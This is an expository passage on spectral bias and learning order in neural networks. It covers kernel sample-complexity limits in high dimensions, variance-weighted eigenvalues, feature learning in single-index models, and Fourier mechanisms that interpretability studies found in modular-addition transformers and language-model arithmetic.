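Separating the two explanations requires keeping the response frequency fixed and changing only the direction, which Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did in 2021 with another version of their planted wave. They replaced ‖X‖ with the strength of a particular pattern of diagonal stripes in the picture, and varied the width of the stripes while keeping f at 0.038. Even at the same response frequency, all six CIFAR10 networks learned the wave most readily when the stripes were broad, a pattern that is also strongest in natural photographs. The researchers suggest that the data are effectively denser in those directions, but they cannot rule out that the convolutional design is responsible.

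## Which patterns come first in high-dimensional data

Networks trained on CIFAR10 learned a planted wave most easily along the directions in which photographs vary most, even when its frequency was the same in every direction. One-dimensional experiments could not have shown this, because a function of one input has only one direction. With the hundreds of directions in a picture, there are so many low-frequency patterns that we can no longer use "low frequencies first" to predict which ones a network will learn.

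### Counting the slow patterns

Polynomials make the counting easy. With one input x, there is one term, or monomial, of each degree: x, x², x³ and so on. With two inputs, there are already three monomials of degree 2: x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². With d inputs, there are about d^k/k! monomials of degree k when d is much larger than k.

| Degree | 1 input | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 784 |
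| 2 | 1 | 55 | 307,720 |
| 3 | 1 | 220 | 80,622,640 |
| 4 | 1 | 715 | 15,862,504,420 |

The 60,000 training pictures of MNIST are plenty for the 784 monomials of degree 1, but there are five monomials of degree 2 for every picture, and more than 1,300 of degree 3. Fitting a separate coefficient to each monomial takes at least as many examples as coefficients. (On a sphere the squares of the inputs add up to a constant, which removes one pattern of degree 2 and leaves the 307,719 spherical harmonics counted earlier.)

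All monomials of degree 2 are slow patterns. The product x₁x₂, for example, changes at a steady rate as either pixel brightens. There are few slow patterns with one input, and 60,000 evenly spaced points determine every wave up to about 30,000 cycles. But with 784 inputs, the degree-2 monomials alone outnumber the data points, so a preference for slow patterns leaves most of the learned function undetermined.

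### What a kernel method can learn from n examples

A kernel method predicts the output at a new input as a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and each training input, with the weights fitted to the data. A very wide network in the lazy regime is one example. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out what such methods can learn when the kernel treats all directions alike and the inputs are evenly spread over a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples n is well below d^(ℓ+1), no such method can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. If n is also well above d^ℓ, kernel ridge regression, a standard method that penalises complicated functions, does as well as that polynomial. Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ therefore takes about d^ℓ examples.

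With d = 784 inputs, 60,000 examples is about d^1.65, between d and d². Taken at face value, the theorem implies that a lazy, fully connected network of any depth would learn only the best linear function from 60,000 evenly spread inputs. It would need about 600,000 examples for degree 2 and 480 million for degree 3. These figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit of large d, but Ghorbani and colleagues report that their analysis is quantitatively accurate from about 100 dimensions.

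Having too few neurons imposes a similar limit, even with unlimited data. If a network in its linear approximation trains only the first layer and has between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons, where d is the number of inputs, it learns polynomials only up to degree ℓ + 1. In simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, such models did no better than a constant guess on the cubic function Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ), which an ordinary network with about d neurons can represent closely.

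A kernel method learns patterns one degree at a time because of how the kernel's eigenvalues are grouped. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning curves and prediction persistence to under-regularization of spectral algorithms*, show that for smooth kernels on the sphere, about d^k patterns of degree k share an eigenvalue of about d^−k. With n examples, the method can learn only about n patterns, so when n is between d and d², it can learn all the patterns of degree 1 but not all those of degree 2. Because the degree-2 patterns have equal eigenvalues, the method treats them all alike and learns none of them well.

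Lu and colleagues place the 2019 theorem in a series of results on such barriers, which includes later work by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari.

### How smooth the fitted function has to be

High dimension also changes how strongly a method must penalise high frequencies. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier-domain Variational Formulation and Its Well-posedness for Supervised Learning*, look for the function h that passes through all the training points and minimises

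∫ (1 + ‖ξ‖²)^(α/2) |ĥ(ξ)|² dξ.

A larger α demands a smoother function, and the critical value is the number of inputs d.

The reason is the cost of a spike. Take a bump of height 1 and width w, exp(−‖x‖²/(2w²)). Its Fourier transform has a height proportional to w^d and extends to frequencies of about 1/w, which fill a region of volume about w^−d. The penalty there is about w^−α. Multiplying the squared height, the volume and the penalty gives

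w^(2d) × w^(−d) × w^(−α) = w^(d−α).

If α is less than d, this penalty falls towards zero as the spike gets narrower. A function with a spike at every training point can then fit the data perfectly with almost no penalty. Narrowing the spikes always lowers the penalty further, so no best function exists. Luo and colleagues prove this, and also that a best function does exist when α is greater than d. Neither theorem covers α = d. They found the solution mentioned earlier, which is zero everywhere except at the training points, numerically. Their calculations leave out frequencies above some limit, which stops the spikes from narrowing indefinitely.

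Penalising a function's squared slope corresponds to α = 2. With one input, this is above the critical value, so the result is the linear spline. With three inputs, the same penalty no longer prevents spikes. With 784 inputs, α must exceed 784, which amounts to penalising derivatives of order higher than 392. Few people would choose such a penalty by hand, but wide two-layer ReLU networks have one automatically, with powers of d + 1 and d + 3 for d inputs.

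A penalty above the critical value rules out spikes, but it doesn't supply the missing information. The smoothest function through 60,000 points is well defined, but most of its 307,720 degree-2 coefficients can still be wrong.

### Variance concentrated in a few directions

Even small ordinary networks classify MNIST digits well, although these theorems seem to imply that a wide lazy network has little chance of learning the task. The mismatch arises partly because the theorems assume evenly spread inputs, while images vary a lot along some directions and very little along others.

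Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give a formula for the effect. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions, and let zᵢ be the position of an input along direction i, measured in standard deviations. A pattern of degree k₁ in z₁, k₂ in z₂ and so on has an eigenvalue of approximately

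λ = c_k · γ₁^(k₁) · γ₂^(k₂) · … · γ_d^(k_d).

Here k is the total degree, and c_k depends on the kernel and the overall size of the inputs. The patterns are products of Hermite polynomials, the first few of which are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, apart from constant factors.

The case of one input variable shows where this order comes from. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2s²)) compares two values of x through the features 1, x/s, x²/(√2·s²) and so on. (Each also has a factor exp(−x²/(2s²)), which is close to 1 when the kernel's width s is large.) If s² is much larger than the variance γ of the data, each feature is typically much smaller than the one before. The strongest pattern is therefore the constant, and the next is x. The third is x² − γ, which is x² with its overlap with the constant removed. Each extra degree multiplies the eigenvalue by γ/s².

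If all the variances are equal, every pattern of the same degree has the same eigenvalue, and the formula reproduces the blocks on the sphere. Unequal variances give these patterns different eigenvalues. If the variances along three directions are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 times s², the Gaussian kernel gives these eigenvalues, relative to that of the constant.

| Pattern | Degree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
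| z₁ | 1 | 0.1 |
| z₁² − 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.01 |
| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 3 | 0.001 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.001 |
| z₃ | 1 | 0.0001 |

A lazy network would learn the cubic pattern in the strongest direction ten times faster than the straight line in the weakest, so the order of learning no longer depends on degree or frequency alone.

The effective dimension roughly measures how much this helps. It is the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals d when all the variances are equal. If the variances of 784 directions fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective dimension would be about 32. A polynomial of degree 4 in 32 inputs has 58,905 coefficients, slightly fewer than the 60,000 MNIST training pictures.

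Karkada and colleagues call their formula an ansatz, or educated guess. They prove it for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, one of them a very wide Gaussian kernel, and test it on images from ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset in the style of CIFAR10. They use the variances and a polynomial decomposition of the labels to predict how the error of kernel ridge regression falls as the number of examples grows. The predictions are close to the measured error, including the constant factors that most theories leave out, and don't require computing the kernel's eigenfunctions numerically.

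The formula is less accurate on simpler data because the distributions are less Gaussian. Its accuracy falls from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and again for tabular data. It also fails if the kernel is too narrow, and for the ReLU tangent kernel it needs a high effective dimension. The counting argument implies that concentrated variance makes learning easier, but concentrated variance also lowers the effective dimension, so too much of it makes the formula less accurate for this kernel.

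Concentrated variance speeds up learning only if the labels depend on the high-variance directions. If a picture's class depended on a pattern that accounts for a millionth of the variance, the same formula would predict very slow learning, no matter how simple the rule was.

The order also seems to hold outside the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks whose internal features changed during training, each on a single Hermite polynomial, and counted the steps until the error fell to 0.1. The training time was proportional to 1/√λ, rather than 1/λ as in the lazy regime, so a pattern with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller took about 100 times as long instead of 10,000 times. Because each network learned only one polynomial, the experiment does not show how learning one pattern affects learning the next.

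### A bias towards the principal modes

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (August 2026) derives a bias towards the principal patterns of the data for networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh and sine, in the limit of first infinite width and then infinite depth. At one setting of the initial weights, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this correlation is nearly the same as the one between the inputs themselves. The kernel's eigenfunctions are then the principal modes of the data set, the patterns of variation that account for most of the differences between examples.

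This is essentially the first-degree part of Karkada and colleagues' formula, in which the eigenvalue of a linear pattern is proportional to the variance along its direction. A kernel that exactly equals the correlation between inputs can fit only linear functions of the inputs scaled to equal length. The ability to fit nonlinear functions has to come from the small differences between the two correlations, which the argument neglects.

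Its best evidence against frequency as the basic concept is the constructed example in which a chosen frequency comes first. The example has a single input x. A preliminary layer turns x into many features of the form sin(wx + b), with the weights w drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The eigenfunctions are still waves, and the wave of frequency ω has an eigenvalue proportional to

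exp(−(ω − μ)²/(2s²)) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/(2s²)).

With μ = 0, the eigenvalue falls as the frequency rises, which is ordinary spectral bias. With μ = 10 and s = 2, the largest eigenvalue is at frequency 10, and the network should learn that wave about 3,000 times faster than the wave of frequency 2. The layers after the preliminary layer are the same in both cases, so spectral bias depends partly on how the inputs are presented to the network.

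### Data on a curved surface

Variances describe how far the data spread in each direction, but they miss the shape of a curved data set. Rahaman and colleagues isolated the effect of shape in 2019 by placing the data on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. At a fraction z of the way around the curve, the distance from the centre is

r = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz),

so the flower has L petals, and L = 0 gives a circle. The target was a sum of ten waves along the curve, completing 20, 40 and so on up to 200 cycles in one trip around it. A six-layer ReLU network received the two coordinates of each of 1,000 points and had to produce the value of the target there.

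On the circle, the network learned low frequencies first, as usual. As the number of petals grew, this bias weakened and the error fell faster. In a second experiment, the network had to predict whether a single wave was above or below a threshold. For the same wave, accuracy rose with the number of petals.

With 20 petals, the distance r rises and falls 20 times in one trip around the curve. A function that steadily increases with r therefore oscillates 20 times along the curve. A function that goes through one cycle between r = 0.5 and r = 1.5 oscillates mostly at frequency 40 along the curve. The network can therefore match a fast wave along the curve with a function that varies slowly with its inputs.

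"Frequency" here has to mean frequency in the input space, because that is what makes a pattern hard for the network to learn. A researcher who measured frequency only along the curve would conclude that spectral bias had nearly vanished.

Curvature may not always help. If a curve folds back so that two stretches far apart along the curve lie side by side, and the target differs between them, the network's output must change sharply over a short distance in input space, even if the target varies slowly along the curve. Rahaman and colleagues show that some shapes make high frequencies easier to learn, but not how often the shape of real data helps.

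### When a shrinking target looks like spectral bias

Engineers and scientists also train networks to solve equations. Such a network takes in one function, for example the load along a stretched string, and outputs another, the shape of the string under that load. People who train these networks often report spectral bias, meaning the relative error is largest in the fine detail of the output.

Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, published in November, examined this claim on the string problem, known as the one-dimensional Poisson equation:

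−u″(x) = f(x), with u = 0 at both ends.

The load f and the solution u are each a list of values at 128 grid points. A sine wave with k half-cycles in the load produces the same wave in the solution, about 1/(π²k²) times as large. The wavenumber k measures how fast the solution changes from one grid point to the next, so it is closer to image frequency than to response frequency. Doubling the load doubles the string's displacement, so the response does not oscillate as the load grows.

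The networks trained on two kinds of random load. In smooth loads, the typical size of wave k falls as 1/k², and in white loads all waves are equally strong. The wave sizes in the true solutions therefore fall as 1/k⁴ for smooth loads and as 1/k² for white ones. Each of the five models trained with Adam for 12,000 steps on 512 new loads per step. Two of the five are Fourier neural operators, which transform their input into waves and apply separate weights to each. Dense networks work directly on the grid values.

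| Model | Result with smooth loads | Result with white loads |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustable multiplier for each of 32 waves | Learns those 32, omits the rest | The same |
| Linear Fourier neural operator | Error differs from wave to wave | Low error, still falling |
| Nonlinear Fourier neural operator | Nearly flat error | Nearly flat error |
| Linear dense network | Flat error | Learns the solution to machine precision |
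| Nonlinear dense network | Flat error | Flat error |

"Flat" means that the error has the same size at every wavenumber beyond the lowest ones. With smooth loads, the nonlinear dense network ended with a typical error of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true solution is about 0.1/k⁴ in size, so it drops below this error near k = 7. At k = 20 the error is about 65 times as large as the true solution. In a plot of relative error, the network would appear to have failed to learn high wavenumbers, although its absolute error there is no larger than elsewhere. The dense networks also reached their final error at essentially the same training step at all wavenumbers where the error exceeds the solution.

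When the model is a single matrix trained by plain gradient descent, the error in how it treats wave k shrinks as exp(−σ_k²t), where σ_k² is the variance of that wave in the training loads. The leftover error therefore comes from waves with little variance in the loads, which the model learns slowly. The order in which it learns the waves depends on the loads and not on the equation. With smooth loads, it learns how to treat wave 10 at one ten-thousandth of the rate for wave 1. With white loads, it learns all waves at the same rate, even though the solutions still contain little fine detail.

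This also suggests why a dense linear network leaves an error that is flat across wavenumbers. Until the network has learned the correct response to a rare, high-wavenumber part of the load, its random initial weights largely determine its response to that part. A random response to a fine wave contains both coarse and fine waves, so the error does too.

Ainslie and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the kernel that governed the last steps of training, including the effect of Adam. In every case where the error had stopped falling, most of it lay in eigenfunctions with very small eigenvalues or, for the 32-wave model, zero eigenvalues. They then counted how many sine waves each eigenfunction effectively contains. The count was one for the linear Fourier operator with smooth loads, and between one and about ten for the nonlinear version. For the dense networks it was about 43, the number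 expected of a random direction in 128 dimensions. An eigenfunction that mixes so many waves gives all of them the same learning rate.

With white loads, in which every wave is equally common, the nonlinear dense network kept its flat error but the linear one did not. The nonlinear network's slow eigenfunctions arise because a training step on one load also changes the outputs for all the others, an effect that a calculation treating each training example separately would miss. When the researchers left this coupling out of the kernel, less than 0.1 per cent of the squared error remained in the slow range.

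In the founding experiments on curves, networks learned low frequencies first even when the high-frequency waves were larger, so a target that weakens as frequency rises cannot explain the order. That explanation is harder to rule out for real images. Xu and colleagues projected MNIST and CIFAR10 onto one direction and reported relative errors for targets that were strongest at low frequencies, so an error of equal size at every frequency would also have looked smallest there. Plotting the absolute errors alongside the relative ones would settle the matter.

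The study covers one linear equation on a small grid, so its flat errors may not carry over to image classifiers. But it does show that a large relative error does not always mean slow learning.

### When "frequency" is the right name

We can say that a network learns low frequencies first only if the error patterns that training reduces independently are waves, and training reduces higher-frequency waves more slowly. Both conditions hold for common networks when the inputs are evenly spaced on a line or circle.

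A model whose patterns are waves does not necessarily learn low frequencies first. Ainslie and colleagues give the simple case of a model that adds fixed sine waves and adjusts only their amplitudes. If the training points are spaced so that the waves don't overlap, the model learns every frequency at the same rate. In the example with shifted features, frequency sets the order, but a middle frequency comes first. In the dense networks for the string problem, the patterns are not waves, so the question of which wavenumber the network learns first has no useful answer.

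For pictures, frequency reliably orders the patterns only along a single principal direction. There, the formula of Karkada and colleagues gives smaller eigenvalues to patterns of higher degree, which oscillate more. Across directions, differences in the variance of the data can outweigh any difference in degree. The patterns that come first are therefore better described as "simple patterns in the directions where the data vary most" than as "low frequencies". This description makes predictions that frequency alone does not. For example, rescaling the pictures so that all principal directions have equal variance should remove most of the order among patterns of the same degree. A lazy network would then treat the 307,720 monomials of degree 2 about equally, with only 60,000 pictures to distinguish them.

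## Learned features and Fourier analysis of trained networks

A lazy network has to spread its examples over hundreds of thousands of slow patterns, because its kernel is fixed throughout training and does not depend on the labels. A network that learns features changes its internal representations to suit the data, so its kernel changes too. If the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, this network can find those directions first and then fit a simple function along them.

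The size of the initial weights largely determines how a network trains. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) explains that large initial weights hardly move, which gives the lazy regime, while smaller ones let a very wide network learn certain low-dimensional targets efficiently. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that theorists can understand the lazy regime precisely, but it does not capture the full power of deep learning.

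### A wave along one unknown direction

Theorists study the difference with single-index models, which are targets of the form

f(x) = g(w*·x).

Here x is a list of d independent, normally distributed inputs, w* is a unit vector that the learner does not know, and the link function g is a function of one variable. Suppose g(z) = sin(2z), where z = w*·x. Since z has a standard deviation of 1, nearly all the inputs lie between z = −3 and z = 3, and the target completes about two cycles in that range. Anyone who knew w* could plot the labels against z and recognise the curve from a few dozen examples.

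A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot use this. It needs about d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, and Ghorbani and colleagues show that with far fewer, it misses the parts of g of degree k and higher. For sin(ωz), the share of the variance at each odd degree k is proportional to ω^(2k)/k!, and the even degrees contribute nothing. The table gives these shares for sin(2z) and the number of examples the d^k rule implies for 784 inputs.

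| Degree | Share of the target's variance | Examples a kernel needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | 784 |
| 3 | 39.1% | 480 million |
| 5 | 31.3% | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | 11.9% | 2 × 10²⁰ |

Taken at face value, the theory implies that the kernel would learn only the linear part of the wave from a hundred million examples, which is about 15 per cent of its variance. To learn a single cubic pattern in w*·x, the kernel has to determine all of the roughly 80 million cubic coefficients, because it gives w* no more weight than any other direction.

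Gradient descent on a single neuron needs far fewer examples. Ghorbani and colleagues note that about d log d examples are enough, where d is the number of inputs, if the link function is suitable and the learner knows it and only has to find the direction. With 784 inputs, that is about 5,200 examples.

### How training finds the direction

The reason is easiest to see by writing both the link function and a neuron's activation function as sums of Hermite polynomials, scaled to have variance 1. Call their coefficients αₖ and βₖ. Let m = w·w* be the overlap between the neuron's direction w and the hidden direction, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Polynomials of different degrees average to zero against each other, and two of the same degree k average to m^k. The correlation between the neuron and the target is therefore

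α₀β₀ + α₁β₁m + α₂β₂m² + α₃β₃m³ + …

Early in training, gradient descent changes the overlap m roughly in proportion to the derivative of this sum, α₁β₁ + 2α₂β₂m + 3α₃β₃m² + …. A random direction in 784 dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√784, or 1/28. If α₁ is not zero, gradient descent pulls the neuron steadily towards w* from the start. If the first non-zero coefficient is α₃, the pull is weaker by a factor of several hundred, and training needs many more examples to average out the noise. Once the neurons point along w*, the network only has to fit a function of one variable.

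The information exponent, p, is the degree of the first non-zero coefficient after α₀. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), earlier work proved that gradient training of a two-layer network needs at most about d^(p−1) examples, or about d if p is 1 or 2. The wave sin(2z) has p = 1, so the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d.

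This count does not account for the frequency of the wave. The target sin(5z) also has p = 1, but its linear part holds less than a billionth of its variance, so the gradient initially moves the weights towards w* only very weakly. Feature learning removes most of the difficulty caused by having many inputs, but a high-frequency wave along an unknown direction can still be very hard to find.

The cubic z³ − 3z has p = 3 and shows how much the method matters. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

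| Method | Examples needed | With 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that treats all directions alike | d³ | 480 million |
| Stochastic gradient descent, each example used once | d² | 610,000 |
| Lower limit for methods that only correlate labels with functions of the inputs | d^1.5 | 22,000 |
| Methods that first transform the labels | d | 784 |

The d² figure comes from *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) and the lower limit from *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), both of which review earlier theorems. The result in the last row is possible, even though the labels have no correlation with any direction, because z³ − 3z is greater than 2 only when z is greater than 2. If the learner keeps only the examples with labels above 2, about 2.3 per cent of them, their inputs have an average position of about 2.4 along w* and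 zero in every other direction. Averaging these inputs therefore reveals w*. From 78,400 examples, about 1,780 remain, and the random error in the average has a length of only about 0.7.

*Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reviews methods that achieve such counts, and *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) reports that simple changes to stochastic gradient descent also come close to the best possible. So the d² in the table applies to one training procedure, and other ways of training the same network can need fewer examples.

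In a multi-index model, the target depends on several hidden directions. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ is relatively easy to learn, because a network can find the first direction from z₁, use it to find the second from z₁z₂, and then find the third. For the product z₁z₂z₃ alone, the network has to find all three directions at once. The leap complexity L is the largest number of new directions the network has to find at once, which is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) cites a count of about d^L examples for neural networks, where d is the input dimension. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* describes rigorous results for general multi-index models as still scarce.

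Most of these theorems assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions. On photographs, a kernel can need far fewer examples if the hidden direction has high variance. The theorems therefore prove that feature learning can have an enormous advantage, but they don't establish how large it is on real data.

### Deeper layers and lower frequencies

Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, used frequency to study what the hidden layers contribute and why deeper networks often need fewer passes through the data. They divided a network at a hidden layer. The lower part turns each picture xᵢ into a list of neuron outputs hᵢ, and the upper part has to turn hᵢ into the label yᵢ. The pairs (hᵢ, yᵢ) form the upper part's effective target. If the lower part places pictures with the same label close together, this target has a low frequency,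 and spectral bias implies that the upper part will learn it quickly.

A one-dimensional wave shows how a layer can lower the frequency. The function cos(8πx) completes eight cycles between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute |x|, and 2|x| − 1 then folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. As a function of this new variable, the wave completes only four cycles. Two more layers of the same kind leave one cycle, which is easy to fit.

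To measure the effective target's frequency on real data, Xu and Zhou smooth the labels over neighbouring hᵢ and calculate how much of the labels' power survives. Repeating this with different amounts of smoothing shows how the power is distributed across frequencies. They trained four versions of the image network ResNet18, each with one fewer block of convolutional layers than the last, on 40,000 CIFAR10 images. Before training, the effective targets in the deeper versions had higher frequencies. During training, these targets moved towards low frequencies faster than those in the shallower versions, and the deeper versions also reached a given accuracy in fewer passes through the data. Xu and Zhou also compared layers within a single tanh network, which had five hidden layers of 500 neurons and was trained on MNIST. By the end of training, the effective target's peak frequency was lower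 in each successive layer.

Xu and Zhou call this tendency the deep frequency principle. The principle did not hold in fully connected networks with 20, 60 and 80 layers, where the deeper networks learned more slowly and had effective targets with more power at high frequencies. With shortcut connections, all three networks learned at almost the same speed and their effective targets had similar spectra. This failure supports the link between frequency and learning speed, because the two changed together even where greater depth slowed learning.

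The direction of cause and effect remains uncertain. Any training that reduces the error tends to bring pictures of the same class together inside the network, so a network that learned faster for some unrelated reason would also have a lower-frequency effective target. Xu and Zhou present the principle as an observation and don't prove it. They also assume spectral bias in the upper part, even though its inputs keep changing while it learns.

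### Neurons that align into groups

Xu and Zhou suggest that a fuller account would have to distinguish regimes of training. They cite a phase diagram that Luo, Xu and two colleagues drew in 2020 for two-layer ReLU networks of infinite width. It has a linear (or lazy) regime, a condensed regime, and a critical boundary between them. The scale of the initial weights determines where a network falls on the diagram. In the condensed regime, the input weights change by much more than their initial size, and those of the active neurons align along a few directions, which is called condensation.

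A group of aligned ReLU neurons can do no more than one neuron. If c is positive,

a₁ReLU(w·x) + a₂ReLU(cw·x) = (a₁ + ca₂)ReLU(w·x).

A network with 10,000 neurons in five such groups therefore computes a function that five neurons could compute. At that point, the network is much less flexible than its number of weights suggests, although the groups can split later if fitting the data requires it.

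Very small initial weights encourage this alignment. The network's output is then close to zero, so the residual is almost exactly the negative of the target and hardly changes while the neurons are small. All the neurons respond to the same nearly fixed errors and turn towards the few directions in which those errors pull hardest. In a single-index problem with a strong linear part, these directions include w*. This does not happen in the lazy regime, where each neuron keeps nearly its original direction.

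The phase diagram assumes two layers and infinite width, and Luo and colleagues established the grouping by experiment. Condensation describes a network's weights. It helps explain how a network can behave differently from a fixed-kernel method, but it does not predict which frequencies the network will learn along the directions its weights take.

### Addition modulo 113

These studies all address the lack of theory. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses opacity instead, using Fourier analysis to work out how one small network adds numbers.

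Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had a single layer with 512 ReLU neurons and four attention heads, which move information between input positions. It received two numbers as symbols that did not indicate their size or order, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

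Inside the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found rotations. Let θ = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and picture a clock hand that turns by the angle θ for every unit added. The network works in these steps:

1. It represents the numbers a and b by cos(θa), sin(θa), cos(θb) and sin(θb), the positions of two clock hands.
2. It combines the two rotations using cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb), and the corresponding formula for the sine.
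3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(θ(a + b − c)), which equals cos(θ(a + b))cos(θc) + sin(θ(a + b))sin(θc).
4. It adds up these scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The cosine in the third step has its largest value, 1, when c is the correct answer. A complete turn of the clock leaves the cosine unchanged, so the calculation is automatically modulo 113. The network needs several values of k because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. Adding the five cosines with equal weights gives that answer a score of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

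### The evidence from ablation

A network can contain waves without using them, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed part of the calculation and measured the effect on the loss. The original loss on all pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 4.7 for a network that scored all answers equally.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the components belonging to the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Ten directions in the space of neuron outputs carry the five cosines and five sines. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from giving every answer the same score. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each contain the sines and cosines of a single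 frequency raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

This evidence is unusually complete because it covers what the network needs, what it can do without, and what most of its neurons compute. Nanda and colleagues also used the method to help explain the network's sudden success, by tracking the loss with the five frequencies removed and with only those frequencies kept. The network mostly memorised until about pass 1,400, then gradually built the rotation mechanism until about pass 9,400, while its error on new pairs stayed high. The error fell only when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

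Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, test the view that grokking occurs when a network stays too long in the lazy regime, where spectral bias slows it down, and generalises only when its features begin to change. In an MNIST experiment with enlarged initial weights, training methods that correct the kernel's error patterns at nearly equal rates shortened the delay, as this view predicts, but also lowered the final accuracy. Switching to an ordinary method after the lazy stage restored the accuracy. This fits the idea that correcting errors at equal rates helps a network through the lazy stage but does not by itself produce good features.

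Spectral bias, a preference for low frequencies, cannot explain why the addition network learned its five frequencies. These frequencies describe oscillation along the list of numbers from 0 to 112, but the network receives each number as a separate symbol, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 90. If we relabel every number by multiplying it by 14 modulo 113, all the sums remain correct and frequency 1 becomes frequency 14. No frequency is therefore inherently lower than another in this task.

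*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) later found the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which different training settings produced different mechanisms, and in which simple one-layer networks used many more frequencies than transformers. An explanation of one trained network therefore does not fully explain another, even for this small task.

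### Arithmetic in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a similar method in three large language models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the internal representation of a number a as a combination of nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 terms encode the last digit, and the period-2 terms encode whether the number is even. They call this shape a helix because it advances along a line while turning around several circles.

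To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on an addition problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the representation of the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine strongest principal components, a general-purpose summary of the same size. For multiplication by 1.5, the full representation raised the score by 7.86, the helix by 5.16 and the principal components by 6.65, so the helix left out something that mattered. Kantamneni and Tegmark are confident about addition but accept that other tasks use additional structure.

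Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same periods based on 10 that it uses for ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where it could instead rotate six steps around twelve positions. When the researchers took the model's result for "6 + 8" partway through an addition problem and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

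Feucht and colleagues traced most of this addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Switching off these 28 reduced the accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form separate groups for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the neurons in each group jointly compute the sum's position on that group's circle. They did not find out how the model converts 14 to February, and they do not assume that other models use the same mechanism.

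The circle of months was real, but the model did not use it for the addition. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* how general this danger is. They calculated the Fourier transforms of many language models' representations of the numbers 0 to 999, along the list of numbers. The transforms for all the models had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The Fourier transform of a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes. People write round numbers more often than others, which is enough to produce them.

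Fu and colleagues then tested whether a simple linear classifier could identify a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer with about 300 million weights. It scored about 0 for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger. They prove that a spike is necessary for this kind of classification but not sufficient. For example, the average representations of numbers ending in 3 and in 4 may differ, which creates the spike, while the individual representations vary so much that the two groups overlap.

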